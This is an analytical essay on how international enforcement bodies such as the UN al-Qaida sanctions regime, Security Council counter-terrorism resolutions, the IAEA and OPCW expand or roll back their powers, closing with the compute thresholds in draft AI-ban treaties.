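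### From one fugitive to a worldwide list

The al-Qaida committee began with a single demand. In October 1999 the Council told the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden, whom the United States had indicted over the bombing of two of its embassies in Africa. If the Taliban did not comply by 14 November, all states would have to freeze the Taliban's funds and ground its aircraft, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999). The sanctions were to end once the Taliban gave him up.

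| Date | Resolution | Whom the sanctions covered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 1267 | The Taliban | Asset freeze and flight ban |
| December 2000 | 1333 | Also bin Laden and his associates | A list of individuals; measures run for twelve months |
| January 2002 | 1390 | Al-Qaida, the Taliban and anyone associated with them | No link to Afghanistan needed; no expiry date |
| July 2005 | 1617 | The same | A definition of "associated with" |
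| June 2011 | 1988 and 1989 | The same | Separate committees for the Taliban and al-Qaida |
| December 2015 | 2253 | Also ISIL, the "Islamic State" | The al-Qaida committee becomes the ISIL and al-Qaida committee |

The most important change came in January 2002. The Taliban had just lost power and could no longer hand over anyone, so the original reason for the sanctions had gone. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1390 (2002)* (2002) ended the flight ban, continued the asset freeze on bin Laden and his associates, and added a travel ban and an arms embargo. People could now be listed wherever they lived. The measures of December 2000 would have lapsed after twelve months unless renewed, but the new ones were only subject to a review after a year, when the Council could either let them continue or improve them.

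The sunset clause expired four months after the attacks of September 2001, while governments were still frightened, and it failed in the same way as in the two-member model. The Council replaced it with a rule that the sanctions would continue unless the Council ended them.

Until 2005, nobody had defined what it meant to be associated with al-Qaida. The definition adopted that year covered people who finance, recruit for or arm the listed groups "or any cell, affiliate, splinter group or derivative thereof", according to UN News' *Sanctions against Al-Qaida, Taliban strengthened by Security Council*. It narrowed the rule by replacing a vague phrase with a list of acts, but it also covered groups that did not yet exist. ISIL grew out of al-Qaida's Iraqi branch, which had been listed since 2004, and split from al-Qaida in 2014. Since ISIL was plainly a splinter group, the Council could apply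 the existing sanctions to it well before adding ISIL's name in 2015. Much of the apparent expansion in the last row of the table therefore followed from wording adopted ten years earlier.

The Monitoring Team behind this list still has only ten experts, based in New York, with a mandate until June 2027, according to Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. The team relies on governments for most of its information and all enforcement. The Council's 2017 resolution on the regime ran to 33 pages and 105 paragraphs, but the United Nations (2017) noted that members were increasingly concerned that states were failing to carry out earlier resolutions or report on them.

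### Laws for every country

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council met for a few minutes and unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The resolution required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and tighten its border controls. Each government had 90 days to tell a new committee what it had done. The resolution named no country or suspect, set no end date and did not define terrorism.

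Many of these duties came from a treaty on terrorist financing that the General Assembly adopted in 1999. Only four countries had ratified it by September 2001, too few to bring it into force. The Council made some of the treaty's main provisions binding on all states.

The Council did something similar on 28 April 2004, after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's market in nuclear technology. Resolution 1540 requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export. The Council gave the committee that oversees the resolution a two-year mandate. It then extended the mandate by two years, three years and ten years, and after a short further extension renewed it until November 2032.

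The Council went on to make more such laws. In 2014, as thousands of foreigners joined ISIL, it required states to criminalize travel abroad for terrorism. In 2017 it required them to collect airline passengers' booking records and to develop systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify terrorists. The Council had first used this power on bank accounts, and was now using it to decide what governments record about ordinary travellers.

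Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls such changes "authority leaps" to distinguish them from mission creep. The term fits Resolution 1373 well, since governments adopted it openly, all at once and in a crisis. The later laws were smaller steps, but governments, not a secretariat, took each of them by public vote.

Critics accuse the Council of acting as a world legislature. States normally take on new legal duties by choosing to join a treaty, often after a vote in parliament. When the Council held an open debate on Resolution 1540 in April 2004, governments including India's and Pakistan's objected that the Council's fifteen members should not make law for all other states. The permanent members could also veto any rule they did not want applied to themselves. The resolution deals with weapons that terrorists might acquire and does not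 limit the permanent members' own arsenals. Repealing it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

The defence is partly legal and partly practical. The Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace and which peaceful measures to take, and does not require the threat to come from one country. Under the International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion, the Council also makes the first judgment about the extent of its own powers. The practical argument is that treaties are slow. Governments began negotiating one on nuclear terrorism in 1998 and finished only in 2005. Supporters could also point out that both resolutions passed unanimously. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for Resolution 1540 after the drafters made changes.

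The defence is hard to rebut on legality, if only because no court can annul a Council resolution. It is less convincing on consent, because most governments had no vote, although their later conduct is some evidence of consent. Every UN member sent the Council at least one report under Resolution 1373, and all but a handful have done so under Resolution 1540. But writing a report is much easier than running an export-control office, and a poor country may send one to avoid an argument about its export controls.

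The missing definition of terrorism gave governments an excuse to pursue their critics, much as the FATF's rule on charities did. In January 2003 the Council declared that measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law, but it left the definition to states.

### Kadi's twelve years in court

The sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its al-Qaida list on 17 October 2001 at the request of the United States, which suspected that a charity he had founded was financing terrorists. He denied it. The European Union froze his assets two days after the listing. Nobody had warned him, shown him any evidence or told him how to contest the decision, and no UN body would hear an appeal.

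He could not sue the Security Council, so in December 2001 he sued the EU, which had put the list into its own law. In May 2002 the Council of the European Union adopted a new regulation to carry out Resolution 1390, and his case became a challenge to that regulation. The EU's lower court ruled against him in September 2005. It reasoned that the EU had to obey the UN and that it could review a UN measure only against the few rules that bind even the Security Council, such as the ban on torture. It found no breach of those rules.

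On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed that ruling. The judges said they were reviewing an EU regulation, not the UN resolution behind it, and that all EU regulations must respect fundamental rights. They found that this regulation violated Kadi's rights because he had never been told the reasons for the freeze, so he could not contest them and no judge could check them. They annulled the freeze as it applied to him but left it in place for three months to give the EU time to fix the procedure.

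The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. He sued a second time. The lower court annulled the new listing in September 2010, and the Court of Justice confirmed the result on 18 July 2013. It held that when a listed person contests the reasons, the EU authorities must produce enough information or evidence to support at least one of them. Most of the reasons given for listing Kadi were specific enough to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence for any of them. The EU had seen only the committee's summary, never the evidence itself.

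By then the UN committee had already taken him off its list, in October 2012. The European judges objected that nobody outside a few governments could tell whether the suspicion against him was justified, but their rulings do not establish that it was baseless. An American federal court with access to classified material upheld the separate American sanctions on him in March 2012, and the United States lifted them only in November 2014.

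Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, had a similar experience. He lived in Campione, an Italian enclave in Switzerland of less than two square kilometres. Because Switzerland applied the UN travel ban, for several years he could hardly leave. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 without bringing charges, but he stayed on the list until 2009. A judge in Canada compared the sanctions regime to Kafka's *The Trial*.

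### How the Council gave ground

The Council changed its removal procedure in small steps. At first, a listed person had to persuade a government to take up the case. In December 2006 the Council set up a "focal point", an office in the UN secretariat that accepts petitions directly and passes them on to the governments concerned. Its staff could not assess the petitions, and every committee member still had to agree to a removal. In 2008 the Council told the al-Qaida committee to publish its reasons for each listing and to review the entire list. Over the next two years the committee examined 488 names and removed 45, including those of some people who had died.

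In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, the Council created the Ombudsperson, an independent official who investigates petitions from people and organizations on the al-Qaida list. The first was Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge. She could question governments, meet the petitioner and report to the committee, but any one committee member could still keep a name on the list. The EU's lower court pointed to this weakness in September 2010.

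In June 2011 the Council changed how names are removed from the list. Before then, a single objection was enough to keep a person on it. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. The reform changed only what happens when members disagree, and left the membership, the voting rule and the evidence the same.

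The United Nations (2024) reported that 100 cases had completed the process. Petitioners succeeded in 70 of them, which removed 65 people and 28 organizations from the list, and failed in the other 30. At the time, the list held about 250 people and 90 organizations.

The 70% success rate is not the share of listings that were mistakes, because people with good cases are more likely to petition and the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a credible basis for the listing today. Someone who did support al-Qaida in 2001 can succeed if they have since stopped. But an independent reviewer would hardly have disagreed with the original procedure so often if it had worked well.

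The office has weaknesses. Governments decide what secret intelligence to share with it. The post was vacant for almost a year after the second Ombudsperson left in August 2017 with no successor in place. The office also covers only the ISIL and al-Qaida list. People on the other lists still have to use the focal point, which the Council strengthened in 2024, but its findings remain easier to override than the Ombudsperson's.

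In 2013 the EU's judges held that the Ombudsperson's procedure, though an improvement, still did not provide effective judicial protection. Powerful petitioners can also be removed from the list by a vote of the Council itself. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaida's branch in Syria, was still listed eleven months after he took power in Damascus. The Council voted to remove him in November 2025, shortly before he visited the White House.

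The UN Security Council also loosened its asset freezes to let aid through. In 1999 it had allowed only case-by-case humanitarian exceptions. In December 2002 it let governments release money that listed people needed for food, rent and medicine. Aid agencies had a different problem, because an agency that pays local taxes or hires a truck in a town controlled by a listed group may be breaking the freeze, and its bank may refuse to make the payment.

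In December 2022 the Council therefore exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes. Fourteen members voted in favour, and India abstained because it feared that terrorist groups would exploit the exemption. For the ISIL and al-Qaida list, the exemption initially ran for only two years. The Council renewed it in December 2024 without an end date, so even a temporary reduction in the Council's powers became permanent.

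### Why the list shrank back and the law-making stayed

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, Kreuder-Sonnen asks why some powers that international organizations take in a crisis become permanent ("ratchet") while others shrink again ("rollback"). He summarizes the book in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations. After a crisis, those who gained from the new powers want to keep them and those who lost want to restrict them. Both sides try to convince a wider audience, and they argue mostly about proportionality, meaning whether the powers are still necessary, whether they work and how much they infringe on rights.

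On his account, circumstances matter more than eloquence. A measure is easier to defend as necessary while the danger still feels real, and easier to attack when it hurts identifiable people and violates rights that almost everyone accepts.

The disputes over the Council's law-making and its sanctions list differed in how strong the fear of terrorism was and in whom the measures affected. When governments argued over the law-making in 2004, that fear was still high, and the measures intruded only on the sovereignty of states. Supporters could dismiss objections based on the Charter as "legal niceties". The fight over the list peaked between 2006 and 2012, when the fear had faded and opponents could point to people who had lost their bank accounts without a hearing. A few campaign groups began the fight, and sympathetic governments, lawyers and finally the European judges joined them.

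The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both practices, so their power cannot explain why only one survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen finds the same variation in the WHO. Member states added many of the WHO's improvised powers to its permanent rules after the SARS outbreak, but restricted the organization after the swine flu pandemic, which many people thought it had exaggerated.

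The European judges also made it unlawful for the EU's member states to carry out the Council's orders in the usual way, and a freeze has little effect if it does not apply in Frankfurt or Paris. Britain and France sat on the Council and also had to obey the EU's courts, so they had a strong practical reason to want reform. Nobody had similar leverage over Resolution 1373, because even if a defendant successfully challenges the national law a government passes under it, the government must still pass another. The timing is consistent with legal pressure having led to reform, since the Ombudsperson and the 2011 rule each came less than a year and a half after a European judgment. The focal point came too early to fit this explanation, which suggests that argument alone had already achieved something.

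The two explanations are hard to separate with these cases, because the measures people found unjust were also the ones individuals could challenge in court. Both explanations imply that the Council yields more easily on its powers over individuals than on the duties it imposes on governments.

Events after the period the book concentrates on also support the two-member model. Fear of terrorism returned when ISIL seized Mosul in 2014. In 2015 the Council extended the list to ISIL and kept the Ombudsperson, as the model would predict. If the Council's concessions depended only on the public mood, it might have withdrawn them.

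The rollback changed how people get off the list but left the grounds for putting them on almost untouched. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, in *Which post-Westphalia*, describe the Council's counter-terrorism policy after 2001 as an "authoritarian" order that exists alongside the beginnings of constitutional government in the UN, and the Ombudsperson is a fair example of how the two can coexist.

### What vetoes have ended, and what they have kept alive

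Since 2023 Russia, sometimes with China, has used its veto to cut back the sanctions system. A veto has this effect only when a measure lapses unless the Council agrees to continue it.

| Power | If the Council cannot agree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Mali | They end | Ended in August 2023 |
| North Korea expert panel | It ends | Ended in April 2024 |
| North Korea sanctions and committee | They continue | Still in force |
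| Iran sanctions, suspended since 2016 | They return | Returned in September 2025; Russia and China dispute this |
| Iran expert panel | It ends | Ended in September 2026 |
| Iran committee | It continues | Exists, but cannot agree on anything |

In the simplest case, Mali's military government wanted the sanctions lifted, and the experts had criticized its army and the Russian mercenaries who fought alongside it. Thirteen members voted to renew the sanctions, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the whole sanctions regime expired.

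A UN panel had monitored the sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes since 2009. In March 2024 thirteen Security Council members voted to extend its mandate for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the extension. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them, and the United States and its allies refused. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, points to a more obvious motive: the panel's last report had documented Russia's own violations in its dealings with North Korea. Kenyon is a sharp critic of Russia, but it was widely known that Russia was getting weapons from North Korea for its war in Ukraine. The sunset clause in the panel's mandate thus allowed a government to dismiss the people investigating it. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring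 team.

The Iran sanctions came back because diplomats had planned for a veto. The Council first imposed them in 2006, when it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and agreed to suspend them under the nuclear deal of 2015. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore provided that if a party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. This "snapback" uses the same device as the Ombudsperson's rule of 2011, but that rule protects the person on the list, while the snapback favoured the governments imposing the sanctions.

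Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait another six months, with nine members against (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The UN reissued its Iran list on 28 September, and the EU quickly implemented it (Iran Watch, 2025).

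Russia and China say that none of this was valid. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they argue that the three European governments had no right to trigger the snapback, and that Iran's nuclear programme left the Council's agenda on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. The Europeans, the United States and most other Council members say that the trigger was valid and that the old resolutions, the committee and its experts are back. No court is likely to settle the dispute, so each UN member chooses which account to follow.

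In this dispute, a majority of the Council has been able to keep the subject under discussion but not to make the committee function. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's monthly presidency, called a briefing on the committee. Russia forced a vote on the agenda and lost eleven to two, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. The committee itself requires consensus, so Russia and China could block decisions there. In April they opposed an American request to update the list and rejected the secretariat's candidates for the expert panel.

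The dispute also affected committees unrelated to Iran, because members normally agree on all the chairs as a package. By mid-August they had gone a record eight months without doing so, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council again, and a day later Russia and China opposed a push to get the committee working (Massoud (2026), *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had no members during the year for which it was restored, because the Council never agreed on whom to appoint (Nichols (2026), *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

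The panel's mandate expired on 26 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, the United States accused Russia and China of suppressing reports on their own dealings and said it would now focus on finding a chair for the committee and updating the list. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so its opponents cannot end it by refusing to renew it.

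By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The team that monitors the North Korea sanctions is an obvious model. Such a team can publish its findings without Russian or Chinese consent, but countries that reject the sanctions have no duty to answer its questions.

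## How common expansion is across international organizations

A rate of expansion estimated from famous bodies, such as the IAEA, the FATF and the Security Council's al-Qaida committee, can be far too high. Suppose that states create 100 enforcement bodies and 20 of them expand. Ten of those 20 become famous, but only four of the other 80 do. Historians who look only at the 14 famous bodies may conclude that 71% of enforcement bodies expand, when the true figure is 20%.

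The bias affects explanations less, because a veto that preserves an old power works the same way in a famous committee as in an obscure one. But estimating how often mandates expand requires a list of organizations chosen without regard to what later happened to them. Political scientists have built several such lists for international organizations in general. Few of the bodies on them enforce a prohibition, and each list records a different kind of growth.

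### Formal tasks

The most direct count is in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), for which Hooghe, Lenz and Marks tracked 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010. They recorded, for each year, which of 25 policy areas, such as health, trade and energy, each organization was responsible for. They also sorted the organizations by their founding documents. They classed 32 as general-purpose because the founders had set an open-ended aim, such as the European Union's "ever closer union". The other 44 were task-specific, with an aim that the founders had spelled out, such as regulating whaling. Lundgren (2016) gives the IAEA as an example of a task-specific organization.

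| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| New policy areas per year, on average | 0.185 | 0.022 |
| New policy areas from founding to 2010, on average | 6.2 | About 1 |
| New member states per year, on average | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Median number of members, start and end of the period | 7 and 10 | 34 and 97 |

At these rates, a general-purpose organization takes on a new policy area every five or six years, and a task-specific one every 45 years. Task-specific organizations instead grow mostly by gaining members, although some of that growth only reflects the end of colonial rule, which created dozens of new states.

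Hooghe and colleagues attribute the difference to trust. Governments that share a culture or a history can sign a vague agreement because they expect to interpret it in much the same way. Governments with little in common want a narrow text so that they know exactly what they are joining. An enforcement body that needs nearly every state as a member therefore has a strong reason to start with a narrow purpose and keep to it.

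The comparison is partly circular, since an organization that announces at its founding that it will take on new problems can be expected to do so. The link between the founders' wording and growth decades later is still informative, because international judges have readily read unwritten powers into treaties, which might have made the wording matter less.

*Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* tests other explanations. Organizations add more policy areas if their members are similar in religion, culture, region, political system and legal tradition, and usually if their members are more democratic. Dominance by one powerful member makes no reliable difference. The effect of the wording holds up in most versions of the analysis, but in one it is no longer statistically significant once the similarity of the members is taken into account.

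The same pattern appeared in early 2020, when general-purpose organizations were more likely than task-specific ones to widen their scope in response to Covid-19.

These data have two serious gaps for enforcement bodies. The FATF is not among the 76 organizations, and even if it were included, its move from drug money to terrorist financing would probably not count as a change, because the policy areas are so broad that both fall under justice and security. The count also excludes an organization's powers, so the wider access that IAEA inspectors gained in 1997 would not affect the agency's score.

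### What the staff work on

An organization can change a great deal while its formal tasks stay the same. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) measures this change using 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations, posted between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements describe the work that managers want done, and managers have less reason to embellish them because they write them for applicants rather than for governments.

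Liu classified 3,106 of the postings by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the rest into 27 subjects. A posting that covers three subjects counts as one third of a posting for each. An organization's focus on a subject is that subject's average share across the organization's postings.

By this measure, only about 60% of the IAEA's work concerns energy, and much of the rest concerns health, the environment and farming. The agency's job included peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as breeding crops with radiation, from the start, so this breadth is not mission creep.

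To find out what makes organizations take up a new subject, Liu uses a method called difference-in-differences. It compares organizations that an event affects with others that it hardly touches:

effect = change in the affected organizations − change in the others

Suppose that after some event the affected organizations raise their focus on a subject from 5% to 20%, while the others go from 4% to 7%. The second group's rise of 3 percentage points is taken as the change common to both groups, so subtracting it from the first group's 15 gives an estimated effect of 12 points. The method assumes that without the event both groups would have changed by the same amount. Liu checked that their trends had been roughly parallel beforehand.

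The events were the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the negotiation of the Paris climate agreement in 2015. Liu left out organizations that already specialized in the subject and split the affected ones by whether their leading member, the one with the largest economy, gave the subject priority. A country counted as doing so if it mentioned the subject much more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly.

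| Event | Organizations | Change in focus |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Leading member gave AI priority | Up 23.7 points on AI and telecommunications |
| ChatGPT's release | Leading member did not | No significant change |
| Paris negotiations | Leading member gave climate priority | Up 27.5 points on climate |
| Paris negotiations | Leading member did not | No significant change |
| Donald Trump's election in 2016 | Development bodies led by the United States | Down 26.1 points on climate |
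| Donald Trump's election in 2016 | All bodies led by the United States | Down 8.6 points, not significant |

The last two rows come from a separate test, in which Liu compared organizations led by the United States with those led by other countries over the year after November 2016. The United States, the most powerful member of many organizations, had lost interest in the climate problem, although the problem was no smaller. The American-led development bodies turned away from climate work, so this kind of expansion can reverse quickly when the leading member's priorities change.

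Liu interviewed 14 people, half of them in senior posts, with experience of 11 organizations. They mostly described changes initiated by top managers who had guessed what the leading member would like, rather than changes ordered by governments. A former senior official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) explained that its leaders "always need to be relevant". At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many member states wanted more projects with private companies, but had difficulty getting them onto the agenda because Canada was not interested. The bank did more work on gender equality, which Canada did care about.

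Managers sometimes guess wrong or go too far. In 2023 an American treasury official urged the IMF to stick to economics, even though President Biden favoured cooperation on climate.

Liu also used 342,812 records of earmarked contributions to test whether funding came before the expansion. In the 90 organizations that appeared in both datasets, more money for climate work did not lead to more climate hiring one, two or three years later. This counts against the idea that donors' money drove the expansion, but it does not rule out other kinds of pressure, such as a call from a finance ministry or a hint about who will be the next director.

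Liu concludes that staff start expansions, but mainly where the most powerful member wants them. This would explain why neither theory of staff behaviour fully fitted the IAEA's state-level concept, which specialists developed and the United States supported.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Environmental work made up roughly 5% to 20% of all postings throughout the period, so a rise of 27.5 points across 43 organizations, including the UN, would be very surprising. The comparison group for that estimate had only four members, and a fall in their climate work would raise the estimate just as a rise elsewhere would.

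The AI estimate has other problems. AI alone never reached 1% of the work in the postings, so nearly all of the 23.7 points must be telecommunications. Nearly all of the 48 organizations whose leading member gave AI priority were European, and many were agencies of the European Union, which was writing a major AI law at the time. Liu found the same effect after removing the European Commission, but the law also affected other EU agencies. Liu also classed the United States and China as giving little priority to governing AI internationally, although both mentioned AI in their speeches. That judgement is defensible, but it determines which group most of the world's large organizations fall into.

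The largest member economy is also only a rough guide to which country leads an organization. By that rule, the United States leads both the African Development Bank and the Asian Development Bank, though Liu's own account of the Asian Development Bank stresses Japan's influence.

The study provides little evidence about enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty appear in the AI analysis only as part of the comparison group, on the assumption that AI had nothing to do with them. Hiring people to work on a new subject also doesn't give an organization the power to compel anyone. Staff numbers in the UN system grew by only about 3% a year, so Liu mostly measured existing effort moving between subjects.

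Liu's emphasis on the leading member is compatible with the finding by Hooghe and colleagues that a dominant member makes no reliable difference, because the two address different questions. A dominant state may want new work in one decade and cuts in the next, so it can steer an organization closely without making it any larger after sixty years.

### When staff act against their members' wishes

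Growth that the leading member wants is not agency slack. For *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022), Heldt, Mello and colleagues used reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are run. They covered the 16 bodies with a report in a standard format and counted one of them, the World Tourism Organization, twice because it had changed so much, which made 17 cases.

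Slack is hard to observe, so the study looked at how governments reacted. It scored each case between 0 and 1 based on whether members had brought in an outside evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, cut the budget or cut the staff. Two of these reactions were normally enough for a case to count as slack, and 11 of the 17 cases qualified.

They then asked which features of an organization went together with slack. Two combinations accounted for nine of the 11 cases:

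- The secretariat controlled hiring and promotion, and outsiders such as companies or campaign groups had wide access to the organization.
- The secretariat controlled hiring and promotion, the mandate was vague, and top managers had passed much of their authority down to separate departments, which makes it easy to shift blame.

Control over staff was part of both combinations and was present in 10 of the 11 cases of slack, but it was not sufficient by itself. Managers at the Food and Agriculture Organization controlled hiring, yet the organization showed little slack, perhaps because its mandate was precise and many of its staff were on short contracts.

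The IAEA had none of the four features. Heldt and colleagues describe a precise mandate, tight control from the top and limited access for outsiders, and they score the agency as largely free of slack. It gained most of its stronger inspection powers anyway, which fits the view that governments wanted them. An agency designed to prevent slack can therefore still expand.

The measure has obvious weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. It misses slack that nobody punished, and it can count budget cuts that governments made for other reasons. It would also have missed the dispute over the state-level concept, because the IAEA's members responded by demanding an explanation, which is not one of the four reactions it counts. The figure of 11 out of 17 is also not a rate of expansion, because the 11 include the World Health Organization, which is often criticized for having done too little.

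### Organizations that die or go dormant

Other organizations shrink or disappear. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) traced intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed by 2015.

Many of the survivors do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classed about 52% of the international economic organizations she examined as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still meet but make no real progress towards their goals. Gray argues that organizations stay alive if they can attract good staff and give them some freedom. She uses the appeal of the secretariat's host city as a proxy for staff quality.

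In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra similarly found that among 150 organizations, those with larger secretariats tended to last longer, while flexible rules did not seem to help. One possible reason is that a large staff has more people to find new work when the old work runs out. But cause and effect may also run the other way, because governments are unlikely to give a large staff to an organization they expect to close.

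These numbers mean that a rate of expansion among active organizations is too high for organizations in general. Liu's data come from job postings, so they leave out organizations that aren't hiring, which include most zombies and all dead organizations. The 76 organizations that Hooghe and colleagues followed do include a few that collapsed, such as Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization.

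### Three arms-control bodies

The general studies contain so few inspectorates that individual cases are still useful, provided that they include some that closed.

In 2018 the OPCW gained the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. States had founded it in 1997 to oversee the destruction of chemical weapons and investigate their alleged use. Its investigators in Syria could establish that sarin or chlorine had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. A joint panel with the UN had that power until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018, a few months after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, Britain proposed giving the power to the OPCW itself, and member states agreed by 82 votes to 24.

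Governments started this expansion of means, and they chose an organization in which Russia had no veto. The Russian government objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that a technical body was turning into a court. In April 2020 the new investigators named the Syrian air force as responsible for three attacks in March 2017.

The Security Council closed the UN's Iraq inspectorate in June 2007, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining. The Council had set it up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and replaced it with a reformed version, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. The inspectors left just before the American-led invasion of March 2003 and never went back. Later searches found no stockpiles. UNMOVIC continued in New York for four more years with nothing to inspect, funded by Iraqi oil money.

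Those four years were a limited extension of UNMOVIC's life. In 2006 an international commission under Hans Blix, who had led UNMOVIC after leaving the IAEA, proposed that the Council keep a small standing unit of inspectors that it could send to other countries. That would have turned a temporary body for one country into a permanent one for many. The Council did not take up the idea, even though the inspectorate had experienced staff and a well-known advocate.

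COCOM, the Western committee on exports to communist countries, is the third case. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons and advanced technology, which later included computers, from the Soviet bloc. Any member could block another's sale of a listed item. The lists grew during the Korean War, then shrank in 1954 and 1958 because European members wanted more trade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the 17 members agreed to end the committee on 31 March 1994.

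COCOM lasted 45 years as an informal body without a treaty, and it closed when its members no longer agreed on an enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Members still agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides what to export, and none can block another's sale. The system came to cover more countries but with weaker powers, so it makes little sense to ask whether it expanded as a whole.

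### A base rate for enforcement bodies

No reliable base rate of mandate expansion exists for enforcement bodies as a group. Calculating one would require a full list of these bodies, including obscure and defunct ones, with a record of how each one's purposes, reach, means and lifetime changed. Nobody seems to have published such a list. The available numbers allow only a rough estimate for each kind of expansion.

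The best starting point for estimating how often organizations take on new purposes is the rate for task-specific organizations, which is 0.022 new policy areas a year, or 0.66 per organization over thirty years. If additions occurred independently and every organization had the same chance, about 48% would gain at least one new policy area in thirty years. If a few organizations account for most of the additions, the true share is lower. These figures don't include changes within one broad area, such as the FATF's from drugs to terrorism.

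There are hardly any numbers on how often international organizations gain more intrusive means. The IAEA and the OPCW, the two worldwide arms-control bodies with inspectors in the field, both gained stronger powers within about forty years of their founding. This suggests that such growth is common, but two cases are far too few to calculate a meaningful percentage.

The Security Council's record on sanctions is the best evidence of how long enforcement bodies last, because it includes the failures. About half of the sanctions regimes have ended, and few grew as much as the one against al-Qaida. A body set up to counter a permanent danger would probably last longer than most of these regimes.

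## How draft AI-ban treaties provide for their own expansion

We cannot tell from the record of older bodies which powers an AI-ban agency would start with, but supporters of a ban have written two complete draft treaties. Both would let the agency tighten the limits it enforces on AI after the treaty takes effect. Tighter limits would apply the same rules to more companies and laboratories. This would expand the agency's reach, but it would not be mission creep, because the founders would have planned it.

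The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published for MIRI that November, is a second version. Much of the wording is the same, but the two drafts put different governments in charge. Both groups call their numbers guesses, and real negotiators would rewrite much of the text. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what supporters think a ban needs than of what states would sign.

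### The starting limits

Both drafts sort training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. Specialists call such limits FLOP thresholds, after "floating-point operations".

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance and needs the agency's approval.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

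Further training of an existing model has a separate limit of 10^23 operations. These limits are low compared with the 10^25 operations at which the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts. They are also below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

Under the book's draft, a run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. This list widens the ban without a vote, because any newly invented method is illegal in larger runs until the agency adds it. The UN's definition of al-Qaida's associates similarly covered splinter groups that did not yet exist.

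A second limit applies to hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by NVIDIA, must be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 chips running efficiently would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a small run that needs approval, but a prohibited one would be impractically slow.

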